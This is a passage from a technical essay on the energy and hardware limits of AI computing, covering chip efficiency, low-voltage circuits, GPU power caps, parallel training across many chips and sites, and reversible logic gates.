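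The 2026 chips nevertheless support Fu's claim that peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to what a system can deliver. Nvidia advertises that they produce up to 10 times as many tokens (the pieces of words that a language model produces) per megawatt as Blackwell, although their 4-bit arithmetic is at most 2.3 times as efficient. The rest would have to come from faster memory and networks, sparsity and software. This is a manufacturer's best case for one model, but independent estimates also show performance growing faster than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure grew faster because it also takes into account improvements in memory and in the connections between chips.

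Rubin and the TPU 8t also have circuits for training at 4 bits, which was previously only a proposal. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a large model with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell. Each Rubin chip draws at least 1.5 times as much power as a Blackwell chip, so the energy used for training would fall by a factor of about 2.7 at most.

Dettmers' prediction about scaling has until December 2027 to come true, but there is little sign of it so far. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still growing 2.5-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from building more chips, which can continue after each chip's efficiency levels off.

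## Parallel circuits on one chip

A second copy of a circuit doubles both the work a chip can do and the power it draws, so the energy per operation stays the same. Parallelism saves energy only if the copies run more slowly than a single circuit would, because slower circuits can work at a lower voltage.

### Trading silicon for energy

A transistor's speed depends on how far its supply voltage exceeds its threshold voltage, and *The Future of Microprocessors* (2011) treats speed as proportional to that difference. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 volts. Lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.5 volts halves the difference from 0.4 to 0.2 volts, so the circuit runs at half speed. Two copies, taking up twice the silicon, can then do the work of the original circuit. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the supply voltage, so each operation takes (0.5/0.7)² = 0.51 times as much energy as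 before.

The table repeats the step, always with the same total work per second.

| Copies | Supply voltage | Switching energy per operation | Heat per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 V | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.50 V | 51% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.40 V | 33% | 8% |
| 8 | 0.35 V | 25% | 3% |

Each doubling of the silicon saves less energy than the one before. Under this rule the supply voltage has to stay above 0.3 volts, so adding silicon cannot bring the switching energy below 18 percent.

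Chips also tend to cost more than electricity. In the 2020 estimate for training GPT-3, electricity made up $350,000 of the $5 million cost. Using twice as many chips to halve the electricity would save $175,000 but could nearly double the other costs.

More silicon also means longer wires. *The Future of Microprocessors* considers a chip that does 3 × 10¹² operations per second, each involving three 64-bit numbers. Moving every number one millimetre would take 58 watts, most of a desktop processor's power budget, while a tenth of that distance would take about 6 watts. Each copy therefore needs its own local memory, and the method works best when the copies rarely exchange data.

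### The voltage with the lowest energy

Leakage sets a lower limit on the useful voltage, because a slower circuit leaks for longer during each operation:

energy per operation = switching energy + leakage current × voltage × time per operation

Near the threshold voltage, the time per operation starts to rise exponentially, so each operation loses more energy to leakage. The total energy is lowest at the voltage where this extra leakage cancels any further saving in switching energy.

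Dreslinski, Wieckowski and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Threshold Computing*, put this lowest point at 0.25 to 0.35 volts for typical processors, but recommend a higher voltage. Lowering the voltage from 1.1 volts to between 0.4 and 0.5 cuts the energy about tenfold and makes the circuit about ten times slower. Lowering it further to the minimum only halves the energy again, but makes the circuit another 50 to 100 times slower.

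In Intel's measurements, an experimental 32-nanometre Pentium processor used the least energy per clock cycle at an intermediate speed. De, Vangal and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Near-Threshold Voltage (NTV) Computing*, report that it drew 737 milliwatts at 915 megahertz, or 0.8 nanojoules per cycle. At 0.45 volts, its most efficient setting, it used a fifth of that energy per cycle and ran at a tenth of the speed. At its slowest setting, 3 megahertz, it drew 2 milliwatts, or roughly 0.7 nanojoules per cycle, nearly as much as at 915 megahertz.

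| Experimental chip | Voltage | Energy saving | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal (University of Michigan, 130 nm) | about 0.5 V | 6.6× | 11× |
| Phoenix (University of Michigan) | about 0.5 V | 9.8× | 9× |
| Pentium core (Intel, 32 nm) | 0.45 V | 5× | 10× |
| Unit for rearranging data (Intel, 22 nm) | 0.28 V | 9× | up to 300× |

The method can become less effective as transistors shrink. Tech Design Forums' *Near-threshold and subthreshold logic* reports an estimate by David Blaauw, one of Dreslinski's co-authors, that the saving drops from almost sevenfold at 130 nanometres to about fourfold at 32, where leakage is worse. Intel's 22-nanometre chip did better because it used FinFETs.

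Low voltage also magnifies the effects of small manufacturing differences. At 0.4 volts, Dreslinski and colleagues found that nominally identical circuits could differ fivefold in speed, compared with 1.3-fold at normal voltage. Variations in temperature and supply voltage could raise the total spread to 20-fold. Memory is affected most. About one SRAM cell in ten million fails at normal voltage, but 4 percent fail at 0.5 volts. Intel's Pentium had a separate, higher-voltage supply for its cache, which did not work below 0.55 volts. Intel's circuits needed 10 to 20 percent more area to run at low voltage.

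These results matter for Ho and colleagues' ceiling for CMOS, which assumes a supply of about 0.25 volts. At that voltage, circuits made with transistors like those in the experimental chips would run hundreds of times slower than normal. The ceiling is based only on energy, so a chip that reached it might need hundreds of times as much silicon to work at today's speeds.

### Dark silicon

Manufacturers can still double the number of transistors on a chip, but since Dennard scaling ended, doing so has not halved the energy each one uses. If the chip's size and power stay fixed, some transistors must stay off at any given time. Engineers call these dark silicon.

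*Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling*, a 2011 study, estimated that 21 percent of a chip would have to be powered off at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. A later version, *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, explains the method. The researchers used 20 Intel and AMD processors to find the least area and power that a core needs for a given speed. They then applied two forecasts of transistor improvement and searched for the best mix of cores for a set of highly parallel programs. Over ten years and five generations of chips, projected performance rose 7.9-fold with the optimistic forecast and 3.7-fold with the cautious one, compared with 32-fold if it had doubled every generation.

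Part of the shortfall came from the software. In some of the programs, a quarter of the work had to run in sequence, which limits the speedup to fourfold however many cores there are. Much less of AI arithmetic has to run in sequence. The assumption of fixed power also did not hold for AI chips, since the power of Nvidia's chips rose from 300 watts for the V100 to at least 1,800 for Rubin.

Designers also rarely leave silicon empty. *The Future of Microprocessors* gives the example of a 45-nanometre desktop chip with an area of 100 square millimetres and a power limit of 65 watts. The chip would draw almost 90 watts if it were filled with logic (75 million transistors), but less than 10 if it were filled with cache. A mixture of 50 million logic transistors and 6 megabytes of cache just meets the limit, and closely matches a processor that Intel sold at the time.

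Another solution is to use smaller cores. Under Pollack's rule, a core's speed grows only with the square root of its area. A core with a fifth of the transistors therefore has √(1/5), or 45 percent, of the speed. Thirty such cores take up as much space as six large ones but do the work of 13 large ones.

### More arithmetic per instruction and per fetch

GPUs take this approach further. A general processor uses much of its energy to fetch and decode instructions, predict which ones come next and keep track of them. A GPU applies each instruction to many numbers at once, which spreads that energy over more arithmetic. The matrix circuits on AI chips spread it further still. According to Hazy Research (2024), a Stanford University group, the H100's matrix units do 989 × 10¹² half-precision operations per second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 × 10¹². *The Future of Microprocessors*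 reports that, for some tasks, circuits built for a single purpose are 50 to 500 times as energy-efficient as general ones.

Matrix arithmetic also spreads the energy of fetching a number from memory over many operations. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but only 2n² input numbers, or n operations per number fetched. With n = 256, the 80 pJ needed to fetch a 16-bit number from external memory adds only 0.3 pJ to each operation. With n = 10 it adds 8 pJ, more than ten times the energy of the operation itself on an H100.

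Serving many users at once has the same effect, because the chip can fetch each of the model's numbers once and use it for several requests. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on a server with two Nvidia Blackwell cards. When they raised the load from 1 to 16 requests per second, output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens per second, while the two cards' power draw rose only from 662 to 802 watts. The whole server's energy use per token fell by a factor of 3.2.

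### Accelerators under power caps

A GPU normally sets its clock automatically to the highest speed that power and temperature allow, according to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026). An operator can cap the power, which slows the chip. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), by researchers in Erlangen, tested power caps on chips running a language model of 8 billion parameters. The table gives each chip's speed when generating text, and its tokens per joule if it draws all the power it is allowed.

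| Power cap | H100, tokens/s | H100, tokens/J | H200, tokens/s | H200, tokens/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 W | 781 | 3.9 | 572 | 2.9 |
| 300 W | 1,473 | 4.9 | 1,255 | 4.2 |
| 400 W | 1,833 | 4.6 | 1,804 | 4.5 |
| 500 W | 2,028 | 4.1 | 2,064 | 4.1 |
| 600 W | 2,155 | 3.6 | 2,290 | 3.8 |
| 700 W | 2,191 | 3.1 | 2,418 | 3.5 |

The H100 is most efficient when its power is capped at 300 watts, where it produces up to 57 percent more tokens per joule than at 700 watts and keeps two thirds of its speed. The H200 has the same arithmetic circuits but faster memory, which draws more power, so its most efficient cap is higher.

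These savings are far smaller than the five- to tenfold savings of the experimental chips because a GPU's voltage stops falling early as its clock slows. *Going green* (2022) measured the voltage of Nvidia's A100 and found that it stays constant up to 72 percent of the top clock speed, then rises. Below that point, a slower clock doesn't reduce the switching energy per operation, and each operation uses more energy for leakage and other constant power use because it takes longer.

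Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, fitted a formula to this behaviour. Above a transition frequency f_t, the power at clock frequency f is

W = W₀ + a₁f + a₂(f − f_t)²

where W₀ is the constant power and a₂ describes how steeply power climbs at high speed. If performance is proportional to f, the most efficient frequency is √(f_t² + W₀/a₂). A chip with more constant power should therefore run faster, and one whose power climbs more steeply should run slower. For a molecular simulation on the A100, the measured optimum was 990 megahertz, or 70 percent of the top clock speed, close to the point where the voltage starts to rise.

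Slower chips can still be worthwhile where electricity is scarce. Seven H100s at 400 watts use as much power as four at 700. In the Erlangen training test, each chip processed 24,853 tokens per second at 400 watts and 30,271 at 700, so the seven slower chips would process 44 percent more tokens than the four faster ones. If the rest of the server used another 200 watts per chip, the power needed to supply four faster chips would support only six slower ones, and the gain would shrink to 23 percent. The overhead can be even larger. In Luo and colleagues' server, the GPUs used only 55 to 59 percent of the energy.

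Whether the cap has any effect depends on the work. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, found that large matrix multiplications used all the available power at every cap from 200 to 700 watts, while reading and writing memory at full speed took only about 350 watts on an H100. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, found that Nvidia's B300 drew 95 to 97 percent of its 1,100-watt limit for one image model but only 36 to 53 percent for models of an older type.

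For a single stream of text, Luo and colleagues' cards were just as fast with power capped at 400 watts as at 600, because memory limited their speed. At 300 watts, however, the speed fell by a factor of 3.1 and the energy per token rose 2.5-fold, so a cap that is too low can waste energy.

### Does power already limit GPUs?

Cannell and Veedrac argued about this in late 2021. Cannell held that energy was already the main constraint on GPU designers. He argued that if manufacturers doubled the number of transistors without making each one more efficient, the share of dark silicon would double. He saw the specialised units on Nvidia's chips as a sign of this. He assumed clock speeds would stay the same, in which case twice as many active transistors would draw twice the power.

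Veedrac disputed that assumption. Desktop GPUs ran so fast that halving their power would reduce performance only slightly, and laptops got more work per joule from the same silicon by running it more slowly. A chip with more transistors could do the same. Veedrac also thought that specialised units existed because they were more efficient, and that manufacturers could remove much more heat if they needed to.

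The power-cap measurements support Cannell on matrix arithmetic, which uses as much power as the chip is allowed. Ujeniya found that a GPU multiplies matrices of random numbers more slowly than matrices of constant numbers. The operations are the same, but random numbers make more transistors switch, so the chip has to lower its clock speed. Veedrac was right about cooling, since the power of Nvidia's leading chip has risen at least 4.5-fold since the A100.

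The H100 figures also allow a rough estimate of how much extra transistors would help. If density doubled with no saving in energy per transistor, a 700-watt chip could hold two H100s running at 350 watts each. Based on the speeds at 300 and 400 watts, the pair would generate about 3,300 tokens per second, 1.5 times as many as one H100 at 700 watts. Veedrac was therefore right that denser chips still help, although there would be no gain if clock speeds were fixed.

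A second doubling would leave 175 watts for each of four H100s. Even at 200 watts each, the four would generate only about 3,100 tokens per second, fewer than the pair. A real chip might do somewhat better, because its circuits could share some of the constant power and designers could lower the minimum voltage. But Veedrac also accepted that such gains were limited and that exponential growth would soon exhaust them.

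## One computation on many chips

When a single chip stops getting faster, developers can use more chips, and they have relied on this about as much as on better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. The machine with the most chips had 27,648 in 2019 and 200,000 in 2025. Performance per watt grew only 1.34-fold a year, so the power these machines needed doubled annually.

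### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. If that part is a fraction p of the work, N processors give

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

If 99 percent of the work is parallel, 1,000 processors give a speed-up of 1/(0.01 + 0.00099), or 91. No number of processors can give more than 100. The energy used depends on how much power the processors draw while idle. If they draw full power, 100 processors run the work 50 times as fast as a single processor but use twice the energy, and 1,000 processors use 11 times the energy.

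John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied in 1988 that people rarely use a larger machine to solve the same problem faster. They use it to solve a larger problem, and usually the parallel part grows while the sequential part stays about the same. Suppose 1,000 processors spend 1 percent of their time on sequential work and 99 percent on parallel work. One processor would take about 990 times as long (0.01 + 0.99 × 1,000) to do the same job. Both formulas are correct, but the 1 percent here is a share of the running time on 1,000 processors, not on one. On one processor, the sequential part would take only about 0.001 percent of the time.

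AI training is much closer to Gustafson's example. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes tests on a Swiss supercomputer using a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). With the problem size fixed, 4,096 GPUs still achieved about 80 percent of the ideal speed-up. If Amdahl's law explained the whole loss, the sequential part would be about 0.006 percent of the work.

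### Does imperfect parallelism rule out runaway progress?

Amdahl's law is part of the argument in hippke's *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* (2021), an essay on whether AI could improve itself at a runaway pace. The essay makes three assumptions:

1. The Landauer limit holds and reversible computing is impractical, so 10²² operations will always cost around 1 euro.
2. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Getting a result in half the time takes more than twice the energy, because parallelism is never perfect and faster clocks use disproportionately more power. Copying a whole AI agent doesn't help in proportion either, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month.
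3. Algorithms eventually stop improving.

From these, hippke concludes that larger models would become too expensive before progress ran away.

The price in the first assumption is reasonable for conventional chips. With electricity at 0.10 euros per kilowatt-hour, it corresponds to 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, almost exactly Ho and colleagues' ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic under the square rule. But that is 200 times the efficiency of an H100.

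The second assumption confuses energy with power. With perfect parallelism, twice as many chips finish in half the time and use the same energy. Energy rises steeply only near Amdahl's limit, and the tests on Alps show that training can use thousands of chips before reaching that limit. Developers use larger clusters mainly to train larger models, which is the case Gustafson described.

Commenters objected that diminishing returns show only that progress must slow at some point, which could be far above human ability. One of them claimed that a computer as capable as a brain could be 10,000 times less energy-efficient and still cost less to power than the minimum wage in many countries. This estimate is somewhat too generous, since the computer would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs 20 dollars an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it were 1,000 times less efficient, the power would cost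 only 2 dollars an hour. In reply to another commenter, hippke said that nobody knows whether anything much more intelligent than people can exist. That is a separate question, which Amdahl's law doesn't help to answer.

### How developers divide a training run

Language models are trained in steps. In each step, the chips run the model on a batch of text and calculate how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors. This set of changes is called the gradient. The next step can't start until the chips have updated the parameters.

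A large model doesn't fit on one chip. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, 25 times the memory of an H100. Even with enough memory, training the largest models on a single accelerator would take years, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) points out.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to divide the work:

- **By data.** Each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups add up their gradients at the end of the step.
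- **Within layers.** A model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer consists mostly of large matrices. Each chip holds part of a matrix, so the chips must combine their partial results in every layer.
- **Between layers.** Each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the chip with the next ones.
- **Among experts.** Some models have several alternative versions of each layer, called experts, and use only one or a few of them for each token. The chips hold different experts and send each token's data to the right one.

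The table applies their formulas to a model with 121 billion parameters (P), 100 layers (L) of two matrices each and a width of 12,288 (d). The batch is 4 million tokens (b), and each method divides the work into n = 8 parts. The last column assumes 16 bits per number and 20 picojoules per bit, the top of Miller's range for sending a bit to another chip.

| Division | Numbers sent per step | For this model (trillions) | Energy (joules) |
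|---|---|---|---|
| By data | 2P(n − 1) | 1.7 | 540 |
| Within layers | 4Lbd(n − 1) | 138 | 44,000 |
| Between layers | 2bd(n − 1) | 0.7 | 220 |
| Among experts | 2bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n | 8.5 | 2,700 |

The arithmetic takes far more energy than the communication. Training needs about 6 operations per parameter per token, or 2.9 × 10¹⁸ for this step, which would use 2 million joules at an H100's peak efficiency. Communication within layers adds about 2 percent to that, and communication for the other divisions adds much less. Communication takes a larger share as developers split the work further. With 1,000 copies of the model instead of eight, communication for division by data would take 77,000 joules, or 4 percent of the energy for arithmetic.

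Waiting can waste much more energy than sending data. If a batch passes in one piece through eight groups of layers, only one group works at a time, so the chips are idle 88 percent of the time. Splitting the batch into m pieces lets the groups work on different pieces at once and reduces the idle share to

(n − 1)/(n − 1 + m)

With 32 pieces, this is 18 percent. Newer schedules fill nearly all of the remaining gaps with other work. But smaller pieces mean smaller matrices, and at 8 bits an H100 has to wait for its memory if the matrices have fewer than about 900 numbers on each side.

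Large clusters divide the work in several ways at once, because each way becomes less efficient the further developers push it. Slicing the matrices in both directions makes traffic within layers grow only with the square root of the number of slices. If network traffic were the only concern, the best way to use 16 times as many chips would be to cut each layer's matrices into four times as many slices and to split both the data and the stack of layers into twice as many parts.

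### The critical batch size

A larger batch gives more chips something to do at once, but only up to a point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate, and more text makes it more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, further text in the same step adds little. In *Power Lines* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues describe the trade-off with the formula

tokens needed = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

where B is the batch size, D_min is the smallest number of tokens that can reach a given quality, and B_crit is the critical batch size. The number of steps is the number of tokens divided by B. Every token needs the same amount of arithmetic, so energy rises in proportion to the tokens.

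| Batch size | Tokens and energy, relative to the minimum | Steps, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 1.1× | 11× |
| Critical | 2× | 2× |
| Ten times critical | 11× | 1.1× |

A developer can therefore speed up a run by using more energy, but each further gain in speed takes much more energy than the last. Increasing the batch size from the critical batch size to ten times that size makes the run at most 1.8 times as fast and uses 5.5 times the energy.

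How far training can spread over more chips depends on how the critical batch size grows with larger runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the sixth root of the computation. Bergsma and colleagues fitted formulas to hundreds of training runs and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens and doesn't depend on model size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) calls the square-root rule the standard finding, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also found that model size has little effect on it.

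A model reaches a given quality with the least computation when it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the critical batch size grows with about the fourth root of the computation under the square-root rule. A run with 10,000 times the computation could use batches 10 times as large, compared with 4.6 times under the older assumption.

### The shortest possible step

Communication delay sets the minimum time for a step. A message between chips takes about a microsecond even on a fast network, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured 4.5 microseconds for the smallest matrix multiplications on an A100. They allow 9 microseconds for a multiplication and its communication together. Their estimate of the largest possible run follows in five steps:

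1. A model with 100 layers of two matrices needs 400 multiplications in sequence, 200 to process the text and 200 to calculate the gradient. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is long enough for 2.2 billion such steps.
3. With 4 million tokens per step, the model sees 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, it can have 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the run takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

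Adding more chips cannot get a three-month run past this "latency wall". At an H100's peak efficiency, however, a run large enough to reach the wall would draw almost 2 terawatts, roughly half of the world's electricity generation. Developers would therefore run out of power before reaching it unless chips became much more efficient.

Chips start to waste time on communication in much smaller runs. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, H100s fall below 80 percent of the speed a single chip can sustain when a run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the growth rate of the time, the largest runs would have reached that size around 2027. The limit for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100 does arithmetic about three times as fast but exchanges data only twice as fast.

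Beyond this point, more chips still speed up training as long as the constraint is bandwidth, the amount of data the links carry per second. Ten times as many chips then make training about five times as fast and at most double the energy per operation. Once delay is the constraint, additional chips increase power use without making training faster.

These estimates depend heavily on the batch size, because the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. If the critical batch size grew with the cube root of the computation, as DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2024, the limit for efficient training would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. The fourth-root rule falls between the cube-root assumption and the one behind the lower limit.

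The latency wall calculation assumes a batch size of 4 million tokens, which already looks too low. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025). With that batch size and everything else the same, the wall would be about 250 times higher, at 5 × 10³³ FLOP. However, the simulation assumes that chips never fail, which makes its results too optimistic.

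### Denser integration

Better connections would raise the limit for efficient training considerably, but only if they reduce delay as well as increase bandwidth. The table gives Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's results for models without experts.

| Hardware | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s with fast links in groups of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| The same, with all delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ |
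| Fast links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links everywhere and delays cut tenfold | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited bandwidth and delays cut tenfold | 9 × 10³¹ |

Shorter delays alone raise the limit 5-fold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold, because when only one improves, the other becomes the bottleneck. Fast links also let developers spread a model over so many chips that all its parameters fit in on-chip memory. The chips then don't need to fetch the parameters from external DRAM, which saves about 5 picojoules per bit.

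Manufacturers have moved in this direction by putting fast links between all the chips in a rack. Nvidia's GB200 racks connect 72 Blackwell chips, and each chip has 18 times as much bandwidth inside the rack as outside it. Each chip's connection outside the rack runs at 400 gigabits per second, the same as an H100's, although a Blackwell chip does 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. Training therefore depends more than before on keeping the heaviest traffic inside the rack.

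Cerebras, the company where Bergsma and colleagues work, makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. The chip has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, enough for 22 billion parameters at 16 bits. Data can move between neighbouring circuits without leaving the silicon, but the energy needed grows with distance. At Miller's figure of 0.6 picojoules per bit for 10 millimetres, sending a bit across the chip's full 215 millimetres takes about 13 picojoules. That is as much as sending it to another chip, so a wafer-scale chip saves energy only if most of its communication is local.

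Stacking memory directly on the processor would shorten the wires between them from millimetres or centimetres to a fraction of a millimetre. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that manufacturers have so far mostly used taller stacks of memory chips next to the processor instead, and that progress on optical links has been slow. Optical links could save a lot of energy, as Miller argues, but they would reduce delay less. Light takes only 50 nanoseconds to travel ten metres through fibre, so most of the 9 microseconds comes from the chips, switches and software.

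Software can reduce that delay. On Alps, the engineers found that training involved many small exchanges of data, each with its own fixed delay. They combined the exchanges into fewer, larger ones, which used the network better.

### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Dividing a training run among distant sites lets a developer use more power than any one site can supply. Epoch AI designed such a run for 10 gigawatts, with data centres near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with about 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would connect the sites, which would hold 3.7 million Blackwell chips in 51,000 racks. At 30 percent of peak speed, the chips would do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run at the time.

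Each site would process a different part of the data, so the sites would have to exchange gradients once per step. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of which are used for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Extrapolating Bergsma and colleagues' results gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run would need 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

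At 16 bits per parameter, a full gradient is about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link that carries 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second can send it in 190 milliseconds, and light takes another 24 milliseconds to go round the ring. The exchange would lengthen each step by less than 5 percent, even if the chips did no computing during it.

Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the buildings and racks. Sending the gradients would also take little energy. It would use 1 percent of the run's electricity only if each link used about 9 nanojoules per bit, which is 450 times Miller's highest figure for a connection between chips.

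The design depends heavily on the batch size. With a batch of 63 million tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3, each step would last 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would add about 80 percent to the training time unless it overlapped with the arithmetic. With 4 million tokens, a step would last 17 milliseconds, less time than light takes to go round the ring. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens is a long extrapolation from Bergsma and colleagues' experiments, which used models of up to about 3 billion parameters.

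Finishing in 100 days would also take about twice as much electricity as a slow run of the same quality, because training at the critical batch size needs twice as many tokens.

The amount of data is large but plausible, since Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens will be available by 2030.

Smaller versions already exist. Google trained Gemini across several sites, with a copy of the model on each group of 4,096 chips, as *Multicluster training* describes. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run, and to spread out only when they can't get enough power in one place.

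### Training that tolerates failures and slow links

Epoch AI's design assumes that engineers have already solved coordination within each site, but failures are a serious problem in a cluster this large. If each chip failed once a year on average, 3.7 million chips would have a failure every 8.5 seconds, or about once every two steps. When all chips work in lockstep, one failure can delay all the others.

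A Google team addressed this problem in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) by dividing the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model. At every step, the groups exchange one of 24 parts of the model, so they exchange each part once every 24 steps. A central program combines the copies from whichever groups are ready, and the others catch up later. The table shows the share of chip time that goes into useful training in the team's simulations. These assume one failure per chip per year, which the team calls an aggressive assumption.

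| Chips | One group, stops at each failure | One group, continues with fewer chips | 8 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

With 2.4 million chips, 16 groups do more than twice as much useful work as one group that continues with fewer chips. If the chips draw the same power either way, the energy per useful operation falls by more than half.

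The looser coupling did not noticeably harm the models. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for ordinary training. The method also needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. These models are thousands of times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's design, so it is still unknown whether quality holds up at that scale.

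Some developers train models over the ordinary internet. *Agora* (2026) explains why larger models can make this easier. If a model's layers grow in width and number together, the arithmetic for each group of layers grows with the cube of the width, but the data it passes on grows only in proportion to the width, so sending that data takes up a smaller share of the training time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training the largest models this way is technically feasible, but that developers are unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade.

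### Serving users and running agents

Running a finished model for many users is far easier to divide, because one user's request doesn't depend on another's. Each copy of the model needs fast links only among its own chips. A model of 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter and fits easily in one GB200 rack, so the 51,000 racks in Epoch AI's design could run 51,000 separate copies. Twice as many racks could serve twice as many users with the same energy per request. Neither the critical batch size nor the latency wall limits how many copies can run.

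Some of the work of training also divides this way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, and the separate attempts need little communication. The same goes for generating artificial training data. Epoch AI expects much of the computation in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to these uses, but it based its design on ordinary training on text because that is the hardest case.

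A single answer is harder to speed up. A language model normally produces one token at a time, and each token has to pass through all the layers in order, so running extra copies of the model doesn't make a reply arrive sooner.

Agents working together on one project face the same limit, and hippke's comparison with pregnancy applies to them. If a tenth of a research project has to happen in sequence, for example because each experiment depends on the last, even an unlimited number of copies of an agent can finish it at most ten times faster. But the copies could work on thousands of other projects at the same time.

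## Reversible circuits that recover their energy

Reversible computing is the only known way for digital logic to use less energy than the Landauer limit, because a fully reversible circuit never erases information. Chips made of ordinary transistors still use far more energy than the limit, so a more immediate use of reversible designs is to return much of the energy on a chip's wires to the power supply instead of turning it all into heat.

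### Gates that lose no information

Most of the gates in a processor, such as AND, lose information. The Toffoli and Fredkin gates, named after the computer scientists Tommaso Toffoli and Edward Fredkin, preserve it. Each has three inputs, a, b and c. The Toffoli gate flips c if a and b are both 1, and always leaves a and b unchanged. The Fredkin gate swaps b and c if a is 1, and always leaves a unchanged.

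| Input (a, b, c) | a AND b | Toffoli output | Fredkin output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 0 | 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 0 | 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 0 | 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 0 | 101 | 110 |
| 110 | 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 111 | 1 | 110 | 111 |

Every three-bit pattern appears exactly once in the Toffoli column and once in the Fredkin column, so each output corresponds to only one input. Applying either gate twice restores the original bits. If c starts at 0, the last output bit of both gates equals a AND b. Designers can build any logic circuit from either gate by setting some inputs to suitable constants, but the circuit produces extra bits that it must store.

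### Bennett's method

Landauer knew that a computer could avoid erasing anything by keeping a record of every step. But the records would soon fill the memory, and according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), he decided that the idea was a dead end. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear the records without erasing them:

1. Run the computation forwards, saving every intermediate result.
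2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the computation backwards, which resets all the intermediate results to 0.

Bennett's method leaves only the inputs and the answer at the end of a computation. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases about 150 bits in ordinary logic and none with Bennett's method. Discarding the two inputs afterwards erases at most 16 bits.

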